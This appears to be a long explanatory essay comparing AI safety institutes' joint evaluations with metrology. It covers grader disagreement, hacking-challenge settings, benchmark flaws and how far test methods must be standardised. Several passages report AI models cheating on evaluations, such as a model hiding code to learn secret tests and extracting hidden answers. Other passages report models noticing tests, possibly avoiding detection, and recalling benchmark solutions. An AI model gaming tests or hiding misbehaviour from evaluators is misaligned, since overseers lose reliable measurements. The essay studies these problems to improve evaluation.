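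The grading errors mostly went in one direction, so they distorted the pass rates. If a grader had been too strict about as often as it was too lenient, its pass rate could have been fairly accurate even with about a quarter of its grades wrong. The better of the two agents averaged a pass rate of 46%, which has an expanded uncertainty of about 8 percentage points from the number of tasks alone. The grader with the lower error rate disagreed with humans on about 36 of every 156 tasks, so choosing a different grader could matter more than which tasks happen to be in the test.

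The institutes sometimes reported different numbers for the same runs. Canada's analysis of the Farsi results gives the better agent's pass rate in English as 57.1%, while France's gives 60%. The figures may differ because the institutes did not treat unassessable tasks the same way. Annotators could mark a task as impossible to assess, for example because a tool had broken, and the pass rate depends on whether such tasks stay in the total.

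The organisers fixed one weakness of the February exercise by keeping the graders' verdicts out of the main annotation sheets, so that the verdicts would influence human annotators less.

### Which settings changed the cyber results?

AISI led the other part of the July exercise, on cybersecurity, with the EU's AI Office and Australia. They tested two models with public weights, which Seah and colleagues call Model E and Model F, on two sets of hacking challenges. Cybench has 40 professional-level challenges, and InterCode has 79 easier ones. In each challenge, the agent has to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a program or decoding a file.

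The three institutes began with a shared baseline. Each agent had ten attempts at every challenge, up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the same tools for running commands and the same temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. The institutes then changed one setting at a time. This is a good way to find out why two institutes might get different results, because a gap between two complete test set-ups could come from any of dozens of choices.

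The choice of challenges made by far the biggest difference. In one set of baseline runs, Model E solved about 68% of the InterCode challenges but 11% of the Cybench ones, and Model F solved 57% and 8%. Saying that a model "solves two thirds of hacking challenges" therefore means little without naming the challenges.

Temperature mattered for one of the models, but the published accounts disagree about which. In their detailed analysis, Seah and colleagues find that Model E did worse at high temperatures and Model F hardly changed. Their list of key findings swaps the two models, and UK AISI repeats the swapped version. The detailed analysis is probably right because it includes the scores, which show Model E's average on InterCode falling by 39% between the lowest and highest temperatures. A foreign institute that read only the key findings would therefore probably have adjusted the temperature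 for the wrong model.

Doubling the token limit to 5 million produced almost no additional successes. Model E used up its tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts at Cybench, but it was mostly repeating itself. Claude Mythos Preview, however, was still improving at 100 million tokens in AISI's later test, so an institute that had adopted the 2025 limit as a general rule would have badly underestimated its abilities.

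Changing the instructions or removing a single tool had no statistically significant effect. When the agents lost their tool for running Python programs, they often ran Python through the command line instead. With different instructions, both models' success rates on InterCode fell by up to 6 points, but the drop could have been due to chance. Seah and colleagues warn that their uncertainties remained wide even with ten attempts per challenge. Any effect of the instructions was therefore too small for this exercise to detect, but two institutes that wrote their own instructions could still get results a few points apart.

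Faults in the test environment may have mattered more than several of the settings. In one InterCode challenge, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another, the agent could not download a file it needed, even though the file opened normally in a web browser. A keyword search found signs of such problems in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. Many of these challenges could still be solved in other ways, so the percentages do not show how many attempts failed because of these problems.

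If three institutes all use the challenge with the wrong file name, they will get similar scores that are all too low. Metrologists are better protected against this kind of shared error when their institutes use very different methods, as they do for the kilogram. AI safety institutes that share their software avoid accidental differences like the one in Singapore's maths score, but they lose a chance to notice errors in the software.

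Outsiders cannot tell from the shared baseline how closely the three institutes agreed, because the main results give success rates for each model, set of challenges and setting, but not for each institute. The exercise provides evidence about what makes scores change, but little about whether AISI, the EU and Australia would have got the same scores.

### Who ran the models?

Adan and colleagues reviewed the publications on all three exercises and recorded what each of the Network's ten members had done. Singapore and the United Kingdom ran models in all three exercises, Australia in two, and the United States, Japan, France, South Korea and the EU in one each. The researchers found no record of Canada or Kenya running a model.

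Both countries still did substantial work. Canada translated prompts into Cantonese and Farsi and judged the responses. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agents, but Singapore ran them on its own platform. Canada's role suggests that national income does not fully explain how the work was divided, but Adan and colleagues could not tell from the documents whether either country had wanted a different role. The reports may also leave out some of the smaller participants' work.

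An institute that only translates and annotates has not shown that it can run an evaluation correctly. It is like a national metrology institute that helped write the protocol for a comparison but never measured the travelling standard. That institute might be able to measure the standard correctly, but its partners would have no result to judge it by.

Running a model is not the same as repeating somebody else's measurement, either. France and South Korea both ran tests in July 2025, but they were trying out variations. South Korea changed the temperature and tested models of different sizes, and France used another model and a new prompt for the grader. The cases in which several institutes ran the same test on the same model are few:

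| Exercise | Test | Institutes that ran it | Scores by institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Maths and reading questions, Llama 3.1 405B | Singapore, UK, US | Published side by side |
| February 2025 | Safeguards in Japanese, two models | Singapore, Japan | Not in the Network's summary |
| February 2025 | Safeguards in Mandarin, two models | Singapore, Australia | Not in the Network's summary |
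| July 2025 | Hacking challenges, two models | UK, EU, Australia | Not in the main results |

Outside these exercises, the US and British institutes also jointly tested two models in late 2024 before their release: an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. They looked at the same areas, such as biology and cybersecurity, but mostly divided the work by using different tests. For cybersecurity, the US institute used a public set of challenges, and the British institute used its own mixture of public and private ones.

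Using two different sets of challenges was sensible given the limited time before a release, because it reveals more about a model than running the same set twice. But it did not test whether the institutes' measurements agreed. If a model solves 45% of one set and 36% of another, the difference may be due to the sets' difficulty.

### How far this is from a key comparison

The Network presented its first exercise as a proof of concept and described all three as ways to improve methods. They were never meant to be key comparisons, so it would be unfair to criticise them for falling short of that standard. But a government deciding whether to rely on foreign scores still needs to know what the exercises lack.

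One weakness was that no institute had to commit to a result before seeing the others'. In November 2024 the experts met every week to coordinate the tests and analyse the results. If the institutes had first sent their scores to a neutral organiser and then debugged their code together, they would have shown both how well they agreed at the start and why they differed. Singapore did publish its original score next to the corrected one. Without the original, outsiders would have seen three scores within 1.6 points of each other and might have concluded that independent institutes agree closely on such tests.

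The stated uncertainties are also incomplete. Singapore's scores have none, so a pilot institute in metrology would have left them out of the draft report. The British and American uncertainties appear to account only for the limited number of questions. None of the three institutes published anything like an uncertainty budget, which would list the uncertainty from the prompt, the scoring program and the hardware. They could hardly have done so in 2024, since one purpose of the exercises was to find out which of these choices matter.

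Outsiders cannot easily check the later results. Seah and colleagues do not name the models they tested in July 2025. Vij and colleagues name theirs but do not say which model got which score. A university repeating the work could run the public tests but would not know which published figure to compare its own with. In a key comparison in metrology, by contrast, participants' names appear beside their results, including the bad ones.

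Finally, a poor result has no consequences for an AI safety institute. A national metrology institute with a large deviation may have to withdraw a published claim or increase its stated uncertainty. AI safety institutes have published no comparable claims about how accurately they can measure a model's abilities, so Singapore had nothing to withdraw when its first maths score turned out to be 6.3 points too low.

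The exercises are more like the European pilot study on charged particles in air, which also helped laboratories find errors they had overlooked. Those laboratories later showed their improvement in two key comparisons. The Network's members have not yet published a second round in which the same institutes repeat a test and report their scores separately.

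## What is an AI evaluation measuring, and against what reference?

If two metrology institutes report clearly different masses for the same weight, at least one is wrong, because the weight has a mass independent of any measurement. AISI and the US institute reported scores of 73.3 and 82.7 for the same model on the same reading test, but they could both be right, because the scores may measure different quantities. We need to know which quantity each score measures to decide whether the two should agree.

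The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) maintains the official vocabulary of metrology. According to JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.1 measurement*, a measurement presupposes a calibrated measuring system, a procedure, and a description of the quantity that suits the intended use of the result. An AI evaluation always has a procedure, but its description of the quantity may be only "coding ability", and it is unclear what anyone could calibrate the questions against.

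### A quantity that its test defines

Metrologists have dealt with a similar problem in the hardness of metals. In a Rockwell test, a machine presses a diamond into the metal with a small force, then a large one, then the small one again. It measures how much deeper the diamond sits at the end than at the start. On the C scale, which suits hard steels, the hardness is:

HRC = 100 − *h* / 0.002 mm

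Here *h* is the extra depth, so a diamond that has sunk 0.08 mm deeper gives a hardness of 60. If the machine holds the large force for longer, the metal keeps creeping, the diamond sinks further and the measured hardness is lower. Because the test is part of the definition, no second method could reveal the steel's true Rockwell hardness the way a silicon sphere can confirm a mass from a Kibble balance.

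*Developing definitions of conventional hardness tests for use by National Metrology Institutes* (Low, Germak and colleagues, 2021) explains that changing any one parameter of a hardness test usually changes the result. The industrial standards allow a range for most parameters, which is good enough for a supplier and a customer but lets national institutes' results differ by more than the institutes would like. An earlier paper, *Establishing a common Rockwell hardness scale using geometrically calibrated standard diamond indenters*, warned that differences between countries' scales could become a barrier to trade. It estimated that a common Rockwell C scale was possible with an expanded uncertainty of about 0.2, or 0.4 thousandths of a millimetre in depth.

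A CIPM working group first collects the settings that the institutes already use. The institutes then vary one setting at a time and record how much the hardness changes. For example, if hardness fell by 0.05 for every extra second under the large force (an invented figure), a laboratory whose timing is uncertain by half a second would add 0.025 to its uncertainty budget. Finally, the group replaces each permitted range with a single value where possible.

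BIPM's one-page *Rockwell Hardness HRC Scale Definition* specifies a diamond cone with an angle of 120° and a tip radius of 0.2 mm, forces of 98.0665 and 1,470.9975 newtons, a 5-second hold at the larger force, and a room temperature of 23 °C. It gives ranges for a few of the timings. For example, applying the extra force may take between 1 and 8 seconds, because the right time depends on how hard the metal is. Because the procedure is specified this closely, metrology institutes can run key comparisons of hardness much as they do for mass.

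The working group debated at length whether to choose the settings that gave the most repeatable results, even if industry did not use them. It decided to pick the most stable values that the industrial standards allowed. A more repeatable test would have made it easier for institutes to agree, but they would have been agreeing on a hardness that industry does not measure.

### Is a benchmark score more like mass or like hardness?

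A benchmark score is a quantity of the second kind. For example, FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* specifies that a model may use up to a million tokens per problem and run Python programs for up to 30 seconds each. The model must submit its answer as a short program, and it gets one point or none. The share of these problems that the model solves under these rules is a good measurand. Two institutes could measure it and compare their results.

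Like a hardness value, the score mainly ranks things. Steel with a hardness of 60 is harder than steel with a hardness of 30, but not twice as hard in any useful sense. Similarly, a model that solves 80% of the problems isn't necessarily twice as good at mathematics as one that solves 40%, because the additional problems may be only slightly harder or much harder.

Reading the score as "mathematical ability" leads to errors, because that description doesn't specify the problems, the tools or the token limit, and many different numbers would fit it. The vocabulary published by India's national metrology institute, NPL India, defines *definitional uncertainty* as the part of the uncertainty that comes from the limited detail in a measurand's definition. Most of the gap between the British and American reading scores was definitional uncertainty. More questions would have reduced the published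 uncertainties but not the gap.

"Ability to help with a cyberattack" is harder to classify. It resembles mass in that people care about it independently of any test: a hospital's computers are at risk or they are not. But it also depends on who is attacking, which system they attack, how well somebody defends it and how much time they have. Once an evaluator has specified all this, one possible measurand is the increase in the attacker's chance of success:

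uplift = *P*(success with the model) − *P*(success without it)

Measuring uplift takes an experiment with people. In an invented example, 30 of 100 novices succeed in attacking a practice network with the model's help, and 20 of another 100 succeed without it. The uplift is 10 percentage points. Its standard uncertainty is √(0.3 × 0.7/100 + 0.2 × 0.8/100), or about 6 points. Doubling this gives an expanded uncertainty of 12 points, which is larger than the effect. With 400 people in each group, the expanded uncertainty would fall to 6 points and the effect would be clear, but only for these novices and this network. Evaluators therefore tend to use automated tests, which cost much less, and infer uplift from the results.

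### One model with three time horizons

In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR summarises a model's skill at software tasks as a *50% time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time. It does not measure how long the model itself runs (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

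GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon depended on what METR did with these attempts:

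| Cheating attempts count as | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | None published |

All three figures come from the same laboratory, tasks and attempts, so laboratory error cannot explain the spread. METR changed only the definition of success. A second institute could repeat the evaluation perfectly and still report a figure more than twenty times as high by choosing a different definition.

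The effect is so large partly because of how a time horizon works. METR fits a curve to the results, roughly of this form:

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time a human needs, *H* is the time horizon, and *β* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, the probability of success is one half. In a simplified, invented case, suppose *β* = 1 and a model attempts only eight-hour tasks. If it completes 50% of them, its time horizon is 8 hours. At 80% the horizon is 32 hours, and at 95% it is 152 hours. Reclassifying a few attempts at the longest tasks can therefore add days or weeks to the horizon, and the curve has to extend well past any task that METR gave the model.

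The right row depends on the purpose. An employer has no use for code that passes only because the model looked at the tests, and would count cheating as failure. Someone who wants to know whether a model could break out of a restricted computer system might find the extraction of hidden code the most informative result, although hours of software work would be a strange unit for measuring it. Discarding the attempts left METR without data on several of the long tasks that matter most, so that choice was not neutral either.

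Institutes could agree on METR's usual rule, as metrologists agreed on five seconds for the diamond. This would remove most, but not all, of the spread. An institute that is better at detecting cheating will find more failures and report a shorter horizon. METR also believes that the wording of the tasks and prompts affects how often a model cheats. An attempt failed for cheating doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task honestly, so 11.3 hours may be too low.

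METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded, from the long-term trend and from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model could not fully automate AI research. That judgment about risk, which a foreign government could accept or reject, did not come from the measured time horizon.

### A frozen model as the object that travels

Laboratories check their hardness-testing machines on reference blocks, pieces of metal whose hardness a better laboratory has already measured. The closest thing in AI is a fixed model with public weights. If two institutes run the same tests on it and get different scores, the difference must come from their test set-ups or from chance. Unlike a physical standard, a model file does not wear out in transit, and the institutes can compare digital fingerprints to confirm that their copies are identical.

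Identical files can still behave differently. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns in its best-practice document that faults in the software that runs a model, or a wrongly configured conversation format, can degrade the model's answers in ways that aren't obvious from the scores. It considers the risk particularly high when evaluators run a model on their own computers, as they would with a frozen model. Even with the randomness setting at zero, answers vary slightly, for instance because of how the computer groups requests.

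A model hosted by its developer makes a poor travelling standard, because the developer can replace it or change how it runs between one institute's test and the next, and the institutes may not notice. METR tested the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version remotely on OpenAI's computers. If a British and a Japanese institute wanted to compare results on these two versions, OpenAI would have to keep both available and unchanged until both institutes had finished.

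The larger problem is that governments want to know about the newest models, and the frozen one will be older and usually weaker. Suppose an institute scores the frozen model 2 points lower than the other institutes do. In a regional metrology comparison, the linking institute's known deviation carries over to the new object. Here, the institute could add 2 points to its score for a new model, but the correction would work only if the new model responds to the set-up as the frozen one did. The July 2025 exercise gives reason to doubt that it would, since temperature clearly affected one of the two models and hardly affected the other.

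Medical laboratories call this problem a lack of *commutability*. A processed reference sample may react differently in a test than a patient's fresh blood does, so a laboratory can measure the reference correctly and still get the patient's result wrong. Similarly, a frozen model can reveal a broken scoring program or a missing tool, but it cannot show that a token limit which was generous in 2024 is sufficient for a model that keeps making progress for 100 million tokens.

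### A private question set

The questions in an AI evaluation are part of the instrument. They act on the model as the diamond acts on the metal block in a hardness test. Two institutes that use different questions are therefore measuring different quantities, and a shared set would fix the definition of the score.

Metrologists have considered something similar. Some Rockwell scales use a small tungsten carbide ball instead of a diamond. The working group could not settle how to specify the ball's material, because balls that meet the industrial standard still deform differently under pressure. One proposal was to buy a large stockpile of balls and make these the definition, so that every institute would use the same balls regardless of their exact material.

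A stockpile of questions is harder to preserve, because a model trained on a question may have memorized the answer. The Network therefore recommends keeping questions or answers private. But an institute testing a hosted model has to send the questions to the developer's computers, so each test relies on the developer not to keep them, or on a contract that forbids it.

FrontierMath's problems are mostly private, but OpenAI paid for the first 300, owns them, and can see the problems and solutions except for 50 that Epoch AI held back, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. This does not show that OpenAI trained any model on them. But a government comparing OpenAI's score with a competitor's would have to trust that it had not, and a reference should make that kind of trust unnecessary.

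Even a secret test set stops being useful once models solve nearly all of it, and scores can rise quickly. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best models went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks. If an institute and its partners took a year to agree on such a set, the set might no longer separate the models they wanted to compare.

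### When the reference is wrong

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an older programming benchmark. Each problem describes a fault in a real open-source program. The model has to fix it without seeing the tests used to check the repair. Experts reviewed 1,699 candidate problems, three to each problem, and kept 500.

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended that developers stop using SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The tests for one problem required a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct repair that gave the function another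 name would fail.

This percentage does not apply to all 500 problems, because OpenAI selected 138 that a model often failed. But 59.4% of those is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. If nobody could solve those 82, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so most of the remaining gap could have come from flaws in the benchmark rather than a lack of programming ability.

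The audit also found an error that would raise scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the reviewers considered almost impossible without inside knowledge. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the problems. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their official solutions, and Gemini recited one task and its solution after receiving only the task's identification number. Because the questioning model had the solutions and might have given hints, OpenAI used a further model to check for this in the worst cases. The exercise shows that all three models had seen some of the material, but it didn't measure how much this raised their scores. The overall scores looked plausible throughout, even though flawed tests lowered them and remembered answers raised them.

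OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it as well and withdrew the recommendation. Its automated review flagged 27.4% of the public tasks as broken, and its human reviewers flagged 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%. If that estimate is right, only 70% of the tasks were sound, so a model that scores 80.3% must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the total. Some of the broken tasks had tests so incomplete that a partial fix could pass.

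Errors occur even in mathematics benchmarks, where each problem has one correct answer. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human checks, Epoch AI released a second version on 12 June that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Expert mathematicians had written and vetted these problems, so expert review alone is not enough to certify a reference.

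Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch AI's posts, reports that scores rose after the correction while the models' ranking stayed broadly similar. This would be expected if a wrong answer key penalises every model that solves the problem correctly. A government that only wanted to know which model was best might not have been misled much, but one that had set a limit, such as requiring extra precautions for scores above 50%, could have put a model on the wrong side of it. Two institutes that both used the first version would have agreed, so their agreement could not have exposed the errors.

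### Humans and averages as references

A human baseline gives a score meaning outside the benchmark. Few people know whether completing a simulated 32-step attack is impressive, but AISI's estimate that it would take a human 20 hours helps them judge. METR makes human time part of the quantity it measures.

However, the time a task takes depends on who does it. An experienced engineer may finish in an hour what takes a recent graduate a day, so the baseline needs to specify who the humans are and what they already know. In METR's formula, only the ratio *t*/*H* matters. If every human time were twice too long, the time horizon would be twice too long as well, and running the model more times would not reveal the error. The Network therefore asks that the baselines themselves be statistically robust. This becomes expensive for long tasks. To test a horizon of 270 hours directly, an institute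 would have to pay people to spend nearly seven working weeks on a single task, and repeat this many times.

Institutes could also use the average of their own results as the reference instead of an external one, as many key comparisons do. Each score would then be compared with the others, which would show which institute's result differed from the rest. But institutes that share software and questions also share the errors in them, so an average of three scores on SWE-bench Verified would still have been affected by every flawed test.

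The Network's advice also makes such a consensus less independent. To detect a model that is running badly, the Network suggests checking early results against the developer's published score and investigating large differences. This is a sensible way to find faults, but an institute that keeps looking for errors until its score matches the developer's has in effect adopted the developer's score as its reference value. Its agreement then adds little evidence that the developer's score is right.

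### Agreeing on a number that does not track risk

A test has *construct validity* if it measures the concept it is supposed to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for properties such as intelligence, which can't be measured directly. The Network has adopted the idea and, in its best-practice document, asks evaluators to define their "measurement construct" in advance, explain why the chosen tasks represent it, and discuss where they don't.

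Evaluators can support such a claim in several ways. If hacking challenges measure the ability to attack real systems, they should cover the main stages of an attack, and models that do well on them should also do well in other realistic tests. Ideally, higher scores should also predict more harm when criminals use the models. A quiz about famous computer viruses could fail all three of these checks and still give highly repeatable results. Ten institutes could all report a score of 91% on it, with very small uncertainties, and still not know whether the model could help someone attack a hospital's systems.

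Hardness has the same limitation, since a low Rockwell number does not itself make a car's axle fail. Engineers use hardness because the test is quick and long experience has linked it to properties they care about, such as strength and wear resistance. AI evaluators have very little such experience. To gain it, they would need records of what people did with many models with known scores, and models change so quickly that the next generation may not follow the same pattern.

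Automation can make the problem worse. The Network warns that it favours whatever a machine can easily score. It is much easier to check whether a model found a hidden piece of text than whether its advice would have helped an amateur persuade a receptionist to reveal a password. The Network's document does not cover studies of human uplift, which would test more directly whether such advice helps people. In an earlier summary of the members' discussions, the AI Security Institute listed as an open question whether evaluators should start from a "risk model", an account of how the thing they measure could lead to real harm. Some participants noted that evaluations are not always about risk.

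### When the model notices the test

Measuring something can change it. A voltmeter draws a little current from the battery it is measuring, which lowers the voltage. According to JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.3 measurand*, the quantity being measured may then differ from the one that was defined, and the result needs a correction. An engineer can easily calculate the voltmeter's effect from its known resistance and correct for it.

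An AI model may behave differently if its instructions look like a test. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment and show considerable awareness of its situation. Evaluators have no formula to correct their results for this effect. Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they are probably being tested, and the Network asks evaluators to report when this happens. It also warns that a model may notice a test without writing that down.

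If several institutes use the same test and the model can recognise it, they will all trigger the same change in behaviour and agree on a misleading result. They could follow the hardness group's approach and add or remove one cue at a time, such as an obviously invented company name, recording how much the score changes. A large change would be a warning, but a small one would be only mildly reassuring, because the model might be reacting to a cue nobody had thought of.

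How a model's awareness of being tested affects the result depends on the purpose of the test. In a test of skill, a model that notices the test can do worse than it is able to, but it cannot show a skill it lacks, except by cheating or remembering the answers. In a test of conduct, such as whether a model lies to its users, it can behave well until the test is over. METR finds it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, since this suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR believes an ordinary pre-release evaluation cannot settle this, because the evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

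### How far measurement science transfers

Metrologists disagree about where measurement ends. Under the current vocabulary, measurement does not apply to *nominal properties*, such as blood group, which sort things into classes without ranking them. A grader's verdict that an answer is acceptable is close to a nominal property. Counting the acceptable answers is measurement, but the count is only as reliable as the grader's verdicts.

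The draft fourth edition of ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), which national standards bodies voted on until July, has a new chapter on nominal properties. It calls determining such a property *examination* rather than measurement, and provides parallel terms for examination uncertainty, calibration and traceability. The drafters also reconsidered whether properties that can only be ranked should count as quantities, and decided to keep counting them. If the draft is adopted, AI evaluators will have an official vocabulary for much of what they do.

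The Network's members are working on the assumption that measurement science can help, and hardness is the best argument that it can. Hardness shows that countries can make a quantity comparable even when it doesn't exist apart from the test. To do this, they need a detailed procedure, experiments on what affects the result, and repeated comparisons.

There are good reasons to doubt that this will be enough. Steel changes slowly, and it doesn't learn from earlier hardness tests or behave differently in a laboratory, as an AI model might. Hardness tests had been in industrial use for about a century by 2021, when Low and colleagues reported that the working group had published only one agreed definition, for the Rockwell C scale. The AI benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, by contrast, went from hard to nearly exhausted in eight months.

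The Rockwell definition lasts because any diamond with the specified angle and radius will do, so a laboratory can replace one that chips. AI safety institutes would need a similar way to replace leaked or exhausted questions without changing what the score means. Exam boards manage something like this by comparing how similar groups of pupils do on old and new papers. The institutes could give both question sets to the same frozen models and adjust for any difference in difficulty, but the adjustment would hold for a new model only if the same questions were hard for it as for the frozen models.

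## Which parts of an evaluation method must be the same?

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra received two scores on the benchmark ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported both in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The benchmark puts a model into small game-like environments without explaining the rules, so the model has to work them out by trying things. People can solve all the environments.

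The two scores come from different harnesses. The lower score came from the foundation's Standard harness, which favours no developer. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the text available to it while it works. A model that has lost its record of earlier moves is likely to repeat mistakes, so better context management could plausibly help a lot in a long game.

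Both scores are correct. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other companies' models, while a government can learn more from the 99.9% about what Astra can do for someone who has OpenAI's software. But if AISI had published the lower score and the US institute the higher one, and neither had mentioned the harness, a third country would have seen a 37-point gap and had no way to explain it.

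### From the model to the final percentage

The harness is only one of the choices that affect a score. Two laboratories also have to test the same version of the model, and should get it from the same provider if they can. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, companies that serve the same underlying model may offer "materially different capabilities", for instance because one accepts only shorter texts or has compressed the model. If the laboratories cannot use the same provider, each should report which one it used.

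Safeguards, the measures that make a model refuse dangerous requests, have to be on in both laboratories or off in both. For example, a model that could answer 80 of 100 chemistry questions but refused 30 of those 80 would score 50% with its safeguards on and 80% with them off. A laboratory that uses a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around the safeguards, also has to describe it, because a better jailbreak might have recovered more of the answers.

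An agent's tools can behave differently from one run to the next, which is easy to overlook. Some of the public test sets used in the Network's July 2025 exercise relied on a language model to simulate the tools, for example by generating a bank's reply to a transfer request, and that reply could change between runs. Seah and colleagues explain that the organisers replaced the simulated tools with fixed ones written by hand, so that agents working in different languages would face the same situation.

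Token limits vary widely. DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026), an article on a Swiss cybersecurity site, cites an example of 500,000 weighted tokens from draft US guidance, while AISI allowed Mythos Preview 100 million. Two laboratories with such different limits could still compare their results at a token count both had covered if each reported its scores at several counts up to its limit. Sampling settings such as temperature usually need only a brief mention in the report, unless the laboratories want to check whether they can reproduce each other's scores.

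The number of attempts matters more than it may appear to. If a model succeeds in a fraction *p* of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is:

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Mythos Preview succeeded 30% of the time on The Last Ones. A laboratory that averages over attempts would report 30% for such a model. One that gives the model ten attempts and counts any success (pass@10) has a 97% chance of recording a pass. One that requires success in more than half of the ten attempts has a chance of only about 5%. An attacker who can keep trying without getting caught needs just one success, so pass@10 may be the best guide to that risk. A company that wants to rely on the model for routine work would care more about how often it fails.

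Laboratories also have to use the same grader and give it the same instructions. In the July 2025 exercise, an agent that refused a harmless request failed the task. A laboratory that treated every refusal as safe would have given a good score to an agent that refused every request. If the grader is a language model, laboratories also have to use the same version, since an updated grader may score the same answer differently.

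Finally, the laboratories have to combine the verdicts in the same way. The Network suggests using average accuracy to describe typical performance and worst-case statistics to assess risk. To use invented figures again, if safeguards hold in 95% of cases in eight languages and 50% in a ninth, the average is 90%, but anyone who speaks the ninth language can get around them half the time.

### The same prompt or the best prompt?

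When laboratories use the same prompt, harness and budget, a difference between their results points to a fault or to chance. But a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly. Suppose that, with a shared prompt, model P scores 60% and model Q scores 55%. After a week of work on each, P reaches 65% and Q reaches 75%. A government that saw only the first pair of scores would think P was more capable and would underestimate Q by 20 points.

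Evaluators use *capability elicitation*, which means adjusting prompts, tools and settings so that a test shows what a model can do. The result depends partly on who makes the adjustments. If one team gets a score of 40% and a more skilled team gets 65% with the same model, the higher score is good evidence of what the model can do, provided the model didn't cheat or remember the answers. The lower score may only reflect the first team's limits.

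This makes it difficult to use a metrological reference value. Averaging the results, as many key comparisons do, would give 52.5% here, which reflects neither the model's ability nor either team's result. The best honest score would be a better reference, but it can keep rising as more teams try, so a laboratory that agrees with it this month may be 10 points below it next month without having done anything wrong.

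Laboratories could agree on how much effort to put in instead of which prompt to use. For example, each might assign two engineers to the model for a week with the same computing resources. Their results would still differ, but the differences would show how much a score depends on the team, which a single laboratory's report cannot show.

### The Network's answer

In its best-practice document of July 2026, the Network distinguished how a model produces its answers from how evaluators judge them. Scoring criteria and graders should always be comparable, so that a difference in scores reflects a difference in the answers. How far to standardize the prompts and settings depends on the evaluation's purpose. To find out whether a particular prompt works better for one model than another, evaluators should hold everything else constant. To find out what a model is capable of, they should test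 it under the conditions in which it performs best.

Elicitation sometimes aims for realistic performance rather than the highest possible score. For example, a sensible prompt for testing how a model will perform in customer service is one that a company might write.

The same distinction can be extended to the whole method:

| Part of the method | To check whether laboratories agree | To find out what a model can do |
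|---|---|---|
| Model version | Same | Same |
| Serving provider | Same if possible, otherwise reported | Reported |
| Safeguards | Same | Same |
| Prompt | Same | Reported |
| Tools and harness | Same | Reported |
| Token budget | Same | Reported, ideally with scores at several budgets |
| Sampling settings | Same | Reported |
| Number of attempts | Same | Same |
| Grader and its instructions | Same | Same |
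| Aggregation | Same | Same |

A reported setting helps another laboratory only if that laboratory can reconstruct the run. The Network therefore asks evaluators to keep complete logs and record the exact version of their code, the prompt templates and the scoring settings.

This is harder when the test concerns weapons or cyberattacks. Canada's AI safety institute favours openness about aims and methods but would withhold sensitive questions and details of jailbreaks, according to the AI Security Institute. The US benchmark DualChem, for example, has 600 questions about chemistry with both harmless and harmful uses, and the best models answer roughly 67% correctly, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Its developer, Scale AI, worked with CAISI, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Scale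 AI keeps the questions private, so a foreign institute would need access to them before it could repeat the test.

### Why evaluators should tune on different questions

An evaluator who tries many prompts and reports the best result tends to report a score that is too high. Suppose a model would answer 70% of a very large set of questions correctly with any of 20 prompts. On a test of 100 questions, each score has a standard uncertainty of about 4.6 points. If the chance errors were independent, the best of the 20 scores would be about 79% on average. The effect is smaller when the same questions are hard with every prompt.

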